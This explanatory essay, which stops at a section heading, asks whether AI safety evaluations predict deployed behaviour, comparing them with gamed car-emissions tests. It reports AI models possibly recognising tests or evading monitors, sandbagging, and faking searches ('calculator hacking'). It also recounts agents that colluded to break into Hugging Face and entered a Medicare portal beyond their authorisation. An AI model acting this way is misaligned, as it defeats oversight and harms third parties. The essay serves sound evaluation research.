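OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results, at 0.8%. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI has trained the model to cheat less, which would be progress, but a model could also score close to zero if it recognised the scenarios as tests of cheating or cheated in ways the graders missed. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors, because evasion can be the most efficient way to earn a reward.

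For this reason, METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use and shared them, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since penalising bad thoughts could teach a model to stop writing them down. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

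On this argument, both high and low rates of misbehaviour could count as bad news. Distinguishing real improvement from better concealment requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's visible conduct in a test, such as how its developer trained it and its internal activity. METR says that a conventional evaluation before release can't settle the matter, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

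## Do evaluation results predict behaviour in use?

One way to check whether a good test result holds outside the test is to measure the same thing in ordinary use. Researchers have done this for European cars, using records that go back to 2001. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The official figures come from laboratory tests in which a car runs through a standard driving cycle on rollers. CO2 emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel a car burns, so researchers can use drivers' fuel records to work out what it emits on the road.

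### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

After the EU adopted mandatory emissions limits for new cars in 2009, official emissions fell by about 3% a year, compared with 1% before, and manufacturers met their 2015 target two years early. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, mostly researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared the official test figures with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They found that new cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017.

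Official average emissions fell by 30% over those years, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Tietge and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only about 10%, from 182 to 163 grams, a little over a third of the official reduction. Buyers of new cars were paying roughly 400 euros a year more for fuel than the official figures implied.

Some of the growth in the gap had causes unrelated to gaming. Air conditioning became standard, for example, and the laboratory test runs with it switched off. But several studies that Tietge and colleagues cite attribute most of the growth to loopholes and to manufacturers optimising cars for the test. When independent organisations measured the resistance a car has to overcome on the road, they got higher values than manufacturers had submitted for the laboratory test. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which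 is when engineers have the best chance to tune a car for the test.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. Manufacturers had met one target by then and didn't face the next until 2020, so less pressure is a plausible explanation. They may also have run out of loopholes, or become more careful under public scrutiny.

The EU began replacing the test in 2017 and has required fuel meters in new cars since 2021. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (European Commission, 2024) puts the gap for petrol and diesel cars from 2021 at 21.2%, about half the gap under the old test. That figure covers only 7% of new cars, most of them from a few manufacturers. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used meter data from about 8 million cars and found a gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Estimates from records that drivers post on a website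 are lower. ICCT (2024) put the gap at 14.1% for 2022, while Díaz and colleagues get 11–12% from the same website. The size of the gap depends on the data, but both sources used by Díaz and colleagues show that it has widened since the new test began.

Official emissions figures were far less accurate for plug-in hybrids, which run on either fuel or a charged battery. Their real emissions were 265% above the official value in 2021 and 401% above it in 2023, mainly because the official calculation assumes people drive on battery power much more than they do. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by measuring a model's behaviour accurately but misjudging how people will use it.

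### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Volkswagen's case involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and outright fraud. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

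Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that manufacturers had to retest cars after selling them, and that the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme found Volkswagen's excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, discovered them by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after the EPA and CARB, California's air regulator, demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

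Repeating the laboratory emissions test would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars' software would have recognised the test every time. Volkswagen's engineers installed that software on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, testers need to measure behaviour under conditions that don't look like a test.

### What it takes to check a forecast

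Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts an outcome measured later. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks do better in their degrees. Similarly, a safety evaluation has it if models with better results before release cause less harm, or at least misbehave less, afterwards.

To check whether evaluation results predict behaviour in use, researchers need a random sample of real use and a definition of misbehaviour that stays the same before and after release. They need to commit to their forecast before they see the outcome, and to compare it with a simple one, such as "the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one". A test that predicts no better than this simple forecast may still find problems, but it isn't much use for predicting how common they will be.

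A forecast can fail for several reasons. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a paper on how well people engage with chatbots, lists three questions to ask in order, and they carry over to safety:

1. Does the label stand for the outcome? If refusing a request doesn't prevent harm, a perfect count of refusals forecasts the wrong thing.
2. Does the grader respond to real differences between models? A grader might do well on replies from older models but misjudge a new model that writes differently.
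3. Do the test cases preserve the differences that appear in real use? A model could be safer on short questions and worse in long conversations, so the result would depend on the mix.

The order matters because changing the mix of test cases can't rescue a label that measures the wrong thing.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that the extensive data developers already collect on how people use their products don't validate safety claims based on benchmarks. Clicks, return visits and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals, but not, for example, whether it helps users check its answers. A model that confidently makes up facts might do well on all three measures.

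### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has published the most direct test of predictive validity so far. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) built on the company's earlier "production evaluations", which use real conversations instead of invented prompts. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

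Suppose a user is discussing a rental dispute with GPT-5.2 and asks it to draft an angry letter to the landlord. The researchers keep the conversation up to that request, remove identifying details, and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A language model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast of how common it will be after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the same grader checks real conversations with it.

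Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with results on "Challenging Prompts", a set of evaluations in OpenAI's system cards. These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because they had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows how some of the results changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The last two columns give problems per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Simulated rate | Rate in real use |
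|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 37.6 → 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 100.3 → 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |

Both methods predicted the rise in hate. For violent wrongdoing, the system-card test predicted the wrong direction of change, while the simulation was almost exactly right. The simulation got the direction wrong for harassment and sexual content, although those rates changed by only 10–25%.

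Across three changes of model, the real rate of a behaviour covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the score was saturated. No model failed a single prompt, so the score stayed the same even when the real rate rose more than fivefold. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven, which is much closer.

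The failure rates on Challenging Prompts are also far higher than the rates in use. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the hate prompts, but about 0.04% of its replies to real users had that problem. Stress tests are supposed to be hard, so the gap isn't a flaw, but it is a good reason for evaluators to follow Yu and colleagues' advice and call such results observed frequencies instead of probabilities.

### How good were the forecasts?

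The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because sexual content is always much more common than extremism and even a crude forecast would get the general order right.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a simple forecast of no change on 11 of 20 behaviours, but on average it was no more accurate. It was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that forecast on eight of 11, but nobody knows before the release which behaviours those will be.

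The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that their simulation didn't reproduce the real system closely enough, and they say they have since fixed part of this problem. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

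Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can find problems nobody was looking for. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running an automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies. If OpenAI had run this search before the release, it would have had a warning. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The timing of the forecasts weakens the results somewhat. OpenAI registered its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before releasing the model. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20. The team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day.

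The first set of predictions didn't significantly outperform Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The final comparison showed a narrowly significant advantage (p = 0.047), but it includes corrections the researchers made after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

A deeper limit is that the same grader judged both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses a subtle kind of deception in both, the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict its grader's verdicts, not how well it can predict harm to users. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and programmers who use the model through other software.

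Simulations are also likely to miss very rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Stress tests are still needed for such failures.

### Outsiders and agents

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

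The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The predictions are too rough to estimate how many users a problem will affect, but good enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

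The method's errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with agents, such as misrepresenting finished work or lying about tools, than for other behaviours. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which an agent could misbehave in these ways.

Simulating an agent's work is harder than simulating a chat because the agent changes things as it goes. If it deletes a file, the file has to be missing at the next step, and letting an untested model use real tools risks deleting real files. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and examples of past tool responses, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.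 Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

This is promising, but a realistic simulation doesn't necessarily give accurate forecasts, and Williams and colleagues haven't yet reported how accurate their predictions for GPT-5.5 agents were. An unrealistic test can also overstate risk. For instance, the six models Hsu and Arnesen studied ignored warnings more often in a test than in real programming work.

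### Written biology tests and laboratory work

Biology tests may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored about two and a half times the expert average on SecureBio's virology questions, which suggests that it could greatly help a novice in a laboratory. But the danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help, and the questions test only what the model knows.

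Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave some of 153 novices access to AI and compared how many in each group completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference of four people versus five if the groups were about equal in size.

The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence. A person with correct instructions can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong, and a written test of the model can't measure these mistakes.

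But with so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI help lowering the success rate to almost zero or doubling it. The models also dated from mid-2025, well before Astra. The trial is also weak evidence about people with some training, who may be held back more by missing knowledge than by poor manual skills.

OpenAI's "High" rating for Astra is therefore not necessarily a false alarm, but the trial does show that a high written score shouldn't be used to predict what novices will achieve. Predicting that from scores would require trials with several models to check whether the higher-scoring ones help people more.

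### When does an incident count against a test?

A serious incident shows that the safety tests failed only if they covered the behaviour and their results implied that the incident was unlikely. In OpenAI's simulated office, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended in a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase. If Astra made one unauthorised purchase in 100 similar tasks for a customer, that would be consistent with the test result, which might even have overstated the risk.

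It can be hard to tell what a test covers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 specify which risks they leave out.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

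Astra's system card came out in September, so its results can't have been a failed forecast of this attack. The card does cover part of the behaviour, reporting that Astra never took a shortcut through infrastructure outside its assignment. But a result for an agent working alone is weak evidence of how hundreds of agents will behave once they have found a way to cooperate. The attack also happened during testing, before any customer was involved, and a forecast of how a model will behave with customers doesn't cover what it might do inside the company developing it.

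OpenAI agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The nearest test in Astra's system card is probably the simulated office, where the model had to respect complicated permissions. But OpenAI supplied the software in that test, and a model that respects permissions there might not do so on another organisation's website. The incident would be evidence against a test if a developer had tested the same model and reported that it stayed out of outside systems.

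AISI's simulation was closer to both incidents because it appeared to leave internet access open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 12% of runs. Such an attack would have badly surprised anyone who had seen OpenAI's result of zero but not AISI's.

### A release that testing stopped

Developers can also use test results to prevent incidents. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests covered the behaviour that had caused trouble over the summer, and OpenAI held the model back even though it had a commercial reason to release it.

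We can't know whether the forecast was right, because OpenAI didn't release the model. If it had, the model might have attacked someone's systems within a week or behaved no worse than its predecessor.

Predictive validity is harder to measure if developers hold back the models with the worst results. The released models will then have similar scores, and a useful test could appear to predict very little. Similarly, if only people who pass a driving test are allowed to drive, nobody can compare their accident rate with that of the people who failed. Among those who passed, the marks may hardly predict accidents, even if the test keeps many dangerous drivers off the road.

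## What does passing a few evaluations allow one to conclude?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model refused all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, and a company concludes that the model is safe for its customers. The result covers 1,000 past replies, but the conclusion covers everything the model will do for those customers. To get from one to the other, the company has to assume four things:

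1. The tests cover the hazards that matter.
2. The model behaved in the tests as it will in use.
3. The tests would have caught a fault.
4. Conditions will stay the same.

If one of these premises is false, the company can still conclude something, but less than it wanted to.

| Premise | How it might fail | What the company can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nobody tested whether the model leaks private data. | The model refuses harmful requests. |
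| Same behaviour | The model recognised the test. | The model is able to refuse such requests, but may not do so for customers. |
| Detection | The grader missed harmful advice written as fiction. | The model gave no openly harmful replies. |
| Stable conditions | The developer later gives the model access to the web. | The model refused such requests before the change. |

The published score is the same in all four cases, much as a met target looked the same in the four situations Bevan and Hood described.

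Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list similar assumptions behind tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators have to assume that they have thought of every route to harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that they have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Without that justification, they argue, nobody should infer anything about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

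### What 1,000 trials without a failure rule out

Suppose all four premises hold, and the 1,000 requests are an independent random sample of the harmful requests that customers will make. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

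For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%, so a perfect score is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million such requests. The true rate may be much lower, but the developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million.

Many tests contain less information than their size suggests. If a developer writes 100 requests and rewords each one ten times, and the wording makes no difference to the model, the test has only 100 independent trials. If the model passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%.

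The bound also applies only to uses like those tested. If one use in 20 is of a kind the test left out, the model could fail in all of those uses, or 50,000 times in a million, and still get a perfect score. Attackers can also keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

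To estimate how often a model will give harmful replies in use, one also needs to know how often people make harmful requests. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind.

They try this on Claude 3 Haiku, using data on real conversations from WildChat. Their main table swaps the refusal rates for sexual content and violence, so those two rows don't multiply out. An appendix pairs them correctly, which gives these results:

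| Kind of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Expected harmful replies per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

With the correct pairing, weighting refusal rates by how common the requests are gives an average of about 81%, not the 85% that follows from the main table.

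The model answers about 1,000 times as many requests for sexual content as requests about self-harm, but this doesn't make sexual content the bigger problem, because self-harm can be fatal. The estimates assume that people in general ask for the same things as WildChat's users, and that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones. Yu and colleagues say they want to show a pattern rather than measure risk precisely.

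In another example, Yu and colleagues estimate how well chatbots respond to American teenagers who talk about a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a "Good" response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers assume that OpenAI's product reaches 59% of the teenagers who seek such advice and Anthropic's only 3%, so they estimate the potential harm from Sol at about 14 times that from Sonnet. Per conversation, the estimated harm is somewhat higher for Sonnet. A parent choosing a chatbot should care about the harm per conversation, while a regulator may care more about the total.

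Converting a test result into money takes even more assumptions. Yu and colleagues start from a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo on requests for copyrighted text, and estimate that a platform with 1,000 daily users would face about $10,000 a year in legal liability. They had no data on how many attempts to get around a model's safeguards involve copyright, so they counted all of them. They also used the ratio of copyright lawsuits to takedown notices as the chance of having to pay. The estimate is a useful rough check on whether a small failure rate could be expensive, but any of these inputs could be far off.

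### How much should a pass raise confidence?

The upper bound describes how often a model fails on one kind of request. To judge whether a model is safe more generally, a reader can use Bayes' rule, which combines an initial belief with the strength of new evidence. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. A safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. After one pass, the probability that the model is safe is

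(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 76%.

What further passes add depends on how the tests are related:

| Evidence | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| No tests yet | 50% |
| One pass | 76% |
| Three passes on independent tests | 97% |
| Three passes on tests with the same blind spot | 76% |
| Three passes on tests that unsafe models pass as often as safe ones | 50% |

Tests are independent if an unsafe model that passes one is no more likely than other unsafe models to pass the next. If three tests miss exactly the same unsafe models, any unsafe model that passes one passes them all, so the second and third passes add no evidence of safety. Real sets of tests usually fall between these extremes.

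The weak correlations among safety benchmarks don't show that they are independent in this way. Two benchmarks can rank models quite differently and still both miss a model that misbehaves only on long tasks, if neither includes long tasks.

A pass can be nearly worthless as evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.3 chance of passing each test. After three independent passes, a reader who initially thought the model had a 50% probability of being safe should raise that to 97%, while one who started at 10% should reach 78%. Both can read the results correctly and still disagree about whether to release the model. If recognising the tests raised an unsafe model's chance of passing to 0.9, the same three passes would bring the first reader only from 50% to 54%.

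### Why a failure usually tells more

In the same example, one failure lowers the probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 7%. This is a much larger change than the rise to 76% after a pass, because a safe model rarely fails this test but an unsafe one often passes it. Many safety tests are probably like this, since evaluators can test only a small part of what a model might do.

A pass on a very demanding test can be more informative than a failure. If only 60% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is safe to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%.

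A failure also needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the grader may have made a mistake or the model may have misunderstood the test, as Hsu and Arnesen think happened in their study of warnings. But evaluators can read the transcript of a failure to see what went wrong, whereas after a pass they have no such record of the faults they missed.

### Does good behaviour in one area imply good behaviour in others?

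If every hazard needed its own test, passing a few evaluations would never be enough for a general conclusion. The passes would give more support to such a conclusion if a single trait drove many kinds of behaviour, because a test of any one behaviour would then partly test that trait.

The best evidence for such a trait comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which harmful training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

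*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers compared the models' internal activity before and after training. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

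This is better evidence for a common cause than a correlation between test scores, because the researchers changed the pattern themselves. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four publicly downloadable models and raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62% by strengthening a single pattern. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), other researchers have found that separately trained misaligned models shift in nearly the same internal direction.

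A few questions might be enough to detect misalignment that spreads from narrow training to other areas. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained narrowly on medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to questions from other areas 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. At a 27% rate, a model would get through 20 independent questions without a misaligned answer about once in 500 attempts.

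However, the effect varies widely between tests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%, but lowered its score on a separate honesty test only from 56.3% to 46.2%. Someone who saw only the honesty scores would have seen a decline but badly underestimated the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 depending on the question.

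The misbehaviour doesn't always spread to everything, either. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, in models that had learned to game real coding tasks. A test of general questions could miss the deception and sabotage.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason not to rely on a clean result. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When the researchers told the model to format its answers as a Python program, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

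The cue doesn't have to involve code. Another model was trained on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Wang and colleagues reported that training a misaligned model on just 200 good examples removed the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation and likewise found that models could do well on the standard questions. But even after 10,000 examples, some models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code they had learned from, which the standard questions alone would not have revealed.

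Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they found that the remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. It isn't clear how often ordinary training produces such hidden conditions, but the possibility is hard to dismiss because real training data can contain a small amount of harmful material mixed with much more harmless material.

When bad behaviours share a common cause, we can infer more from a failed evaluation than from a passed one. A model that praises Nazis after a coding exercise probably has a wider problem. But if a model answers eight standard questions well, it might be safe, or the questions might not have included the cue that changes its behaviour.

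### When a model can't do a necessary step

An inability argument can support a wide conclusion from a narrow test. If every version of a dangerous activity requires a certain step and the model can't help with that step, the model can't make any version possible. For example, an attacker who wants to use an unknown software flaw first has to find one. If a model can't help anyone find flaws, evaluators don't need to test every attack that starts with finding one.

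Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how this might work for hacking. They consider whether a model could help someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice". Evaluators measure how well each group does without the model on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. If non-experts using the model still do worse than apprentices without it, and the exercises represent steps necessary for such an attack, the developer can argue that this particular risk is acceptably low.

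A task that merely resembles the dangerous activity isn't enough. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the argument fails if there is another way to reach the same result. For instance, an attacker could buy a flaw from someone else and use the model only to exploit it. An AI system acting on its own might also find a method that no human evaluator considered.

The evaluators also have to know that the model really can't do the task, and a low score doesn't prove this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

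*Safety Cases* (2024) therefore requires that a model fail the tasks even after evaluators train it to do them. It also requires reasons to think that this training would have revealed the ability, and that the model will remain incapable during use, even if people modify it. These conditions are hard to meet, but an inability argument that meets them is much stronger than a low score from a quick test.

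Inability arguments stop working as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually be unable to argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and would have to argue instead that those abilities wouldn't cause unacceptable harm. This has already happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "High" in biology and "Critical" in hacking. For those risks, OpenAI has to rely on safeguards or on the model's own good behaviour, and tests of both are harder to generalise from.

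### How far does the case against evaluations go?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that evaluations can prove a model has an ability but deny that evaluations can set an upper limit on what it can do, because better tools or further training might always reveal more.

They are less pessimistic about misuse by people than about AI systems acting on their own. To assess misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, which is possible in principle if they have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. Evaluators lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for download.

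A system acting on its own is limited by its own abilities, which it might use better than its evaluators can. It might also hide them. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that honeypots can show that a model is misaligned but can never provide robust evidence that it is aligned.

They also object to using today's results to predict what the next model will be able to do. Developers often look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. But both could appear at once if the same improvement causes them. A common cause makes it easier to infer one ability from the other, but it can also remove the warning period.

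Their argument convincingly shows that a pass doesn't prove safety, but not that passes are worthless. If competent evaluators would find a dangerous ability in 70% of the models that have it, then failing to find it is real evidence that a model doesn't have it. But nobody knows whether the figure is 70% or 10%, especially for new abilities. Researchers can measure how often a test catches models they have deliberately made unsafe, but the result may not apply to models that become unsafe in other ways.

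In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart say that regulators should halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. The case for halting depends not only on the limits of testing, but also on how likely and severe the possible harm is and what people would lose by waiting.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, its main attraction is that developers must write down premises that a system card can leave unstated.

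The template from Goemans and colleagues begins with a broad claim, such as that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk, and breaks it down into claims that evidence can support. Each step has a side-claim explaining why it is valid, for example that the chosen exercises represent real attacks. The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. For example, commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

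Writing out the argument shows where evidence is missing. Goemans and colleagues identify two ways evaluators might underestimate a model: ordinary lack of effort and deliberate sandbagging. They say the claim that these cover every important way is "left as an assumption unsupported by evidence". They think uncertainty about whether such an analysis is complete may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

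They also suggest attaching probabilities to the claims. If the four premises are independent and a developer is 90% confident in each, the probability that all four hold is only 66%. The model might still be safe if one premise is false, but the argument wouldn't have shown it.

Feakins and colleagues think much of the work on AI safety cases has taken the name from other industries without enough of the method. This work concentrates on tests shortly before release, whereas a traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe, they write, because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely gives official approval to a decision already made.

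The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for recording how a developer built a model, such as whether they removed dangerous biological material from the training data. But AI developers may not yet be able to provide all the evidence that aircraft engineers can. Engineers can usually explain why a wing will hold, while AI developers often don't know what a model can do until they test it. Until that changes, AI safety cases will probably have to rely on tests more than aviation does.

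A good safety case also limits how people may use its conclusion. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case" that would require institutions to rely on a system only as far as the evidence allows. The developer would provide evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, and the organisation using the system would show that this evidence applies to its own setting. A hospital that cites a developer's refusal score, for example, would also need evidence about the questions its patients ask and what its staff do with the answers.

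## What makes headline evaluations harder to game?

At the end of their study of English hospitals, Bevan and Hood argued for making targets harder to game rather than abolishing them. Governments had already tried the alternatives, such as grants for particular activities or direct orders from the centre, and those had serious problems too. Bevan and Hood proposed making organisations less certain of what inspectors will measure and when, auditing the data systematically, and inspecting in person, with some visits at random. They expected these changes to reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

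They explain the value of uncertainty with speed cameras. A driver may know where all the cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed triggers them, so slowing down only at a few chosen spots is risky. The procedure can still be public in advance and the details released afterwards, just as people can know how a lottery works without knowing the winning numbers. Uncertainty matters most for very specific targets. A hospital that knows when inspectors will measure waiting times can bring in extra staff that week, but a week's notice is much less help in meeting a general standard of good care.

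Bevan and Hood support inspection visits with the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients. An inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths, which would have identified him in 1988 if someone had applied it to the data from that time. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him if he had known the thresholds, because he would probably have kept the number of deaths below them. Visiting inspectors can also talk to staff, and in research the pair cite on American and Australian nursing homes, inspectors rarely finished a visit without a useful tip-off from an employee. Inspections had also uncovered some of the gaming in the NHS, but its regulators were moving towards self-assessment and data they could check without visiting.

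### Questions that developers can't prepare for

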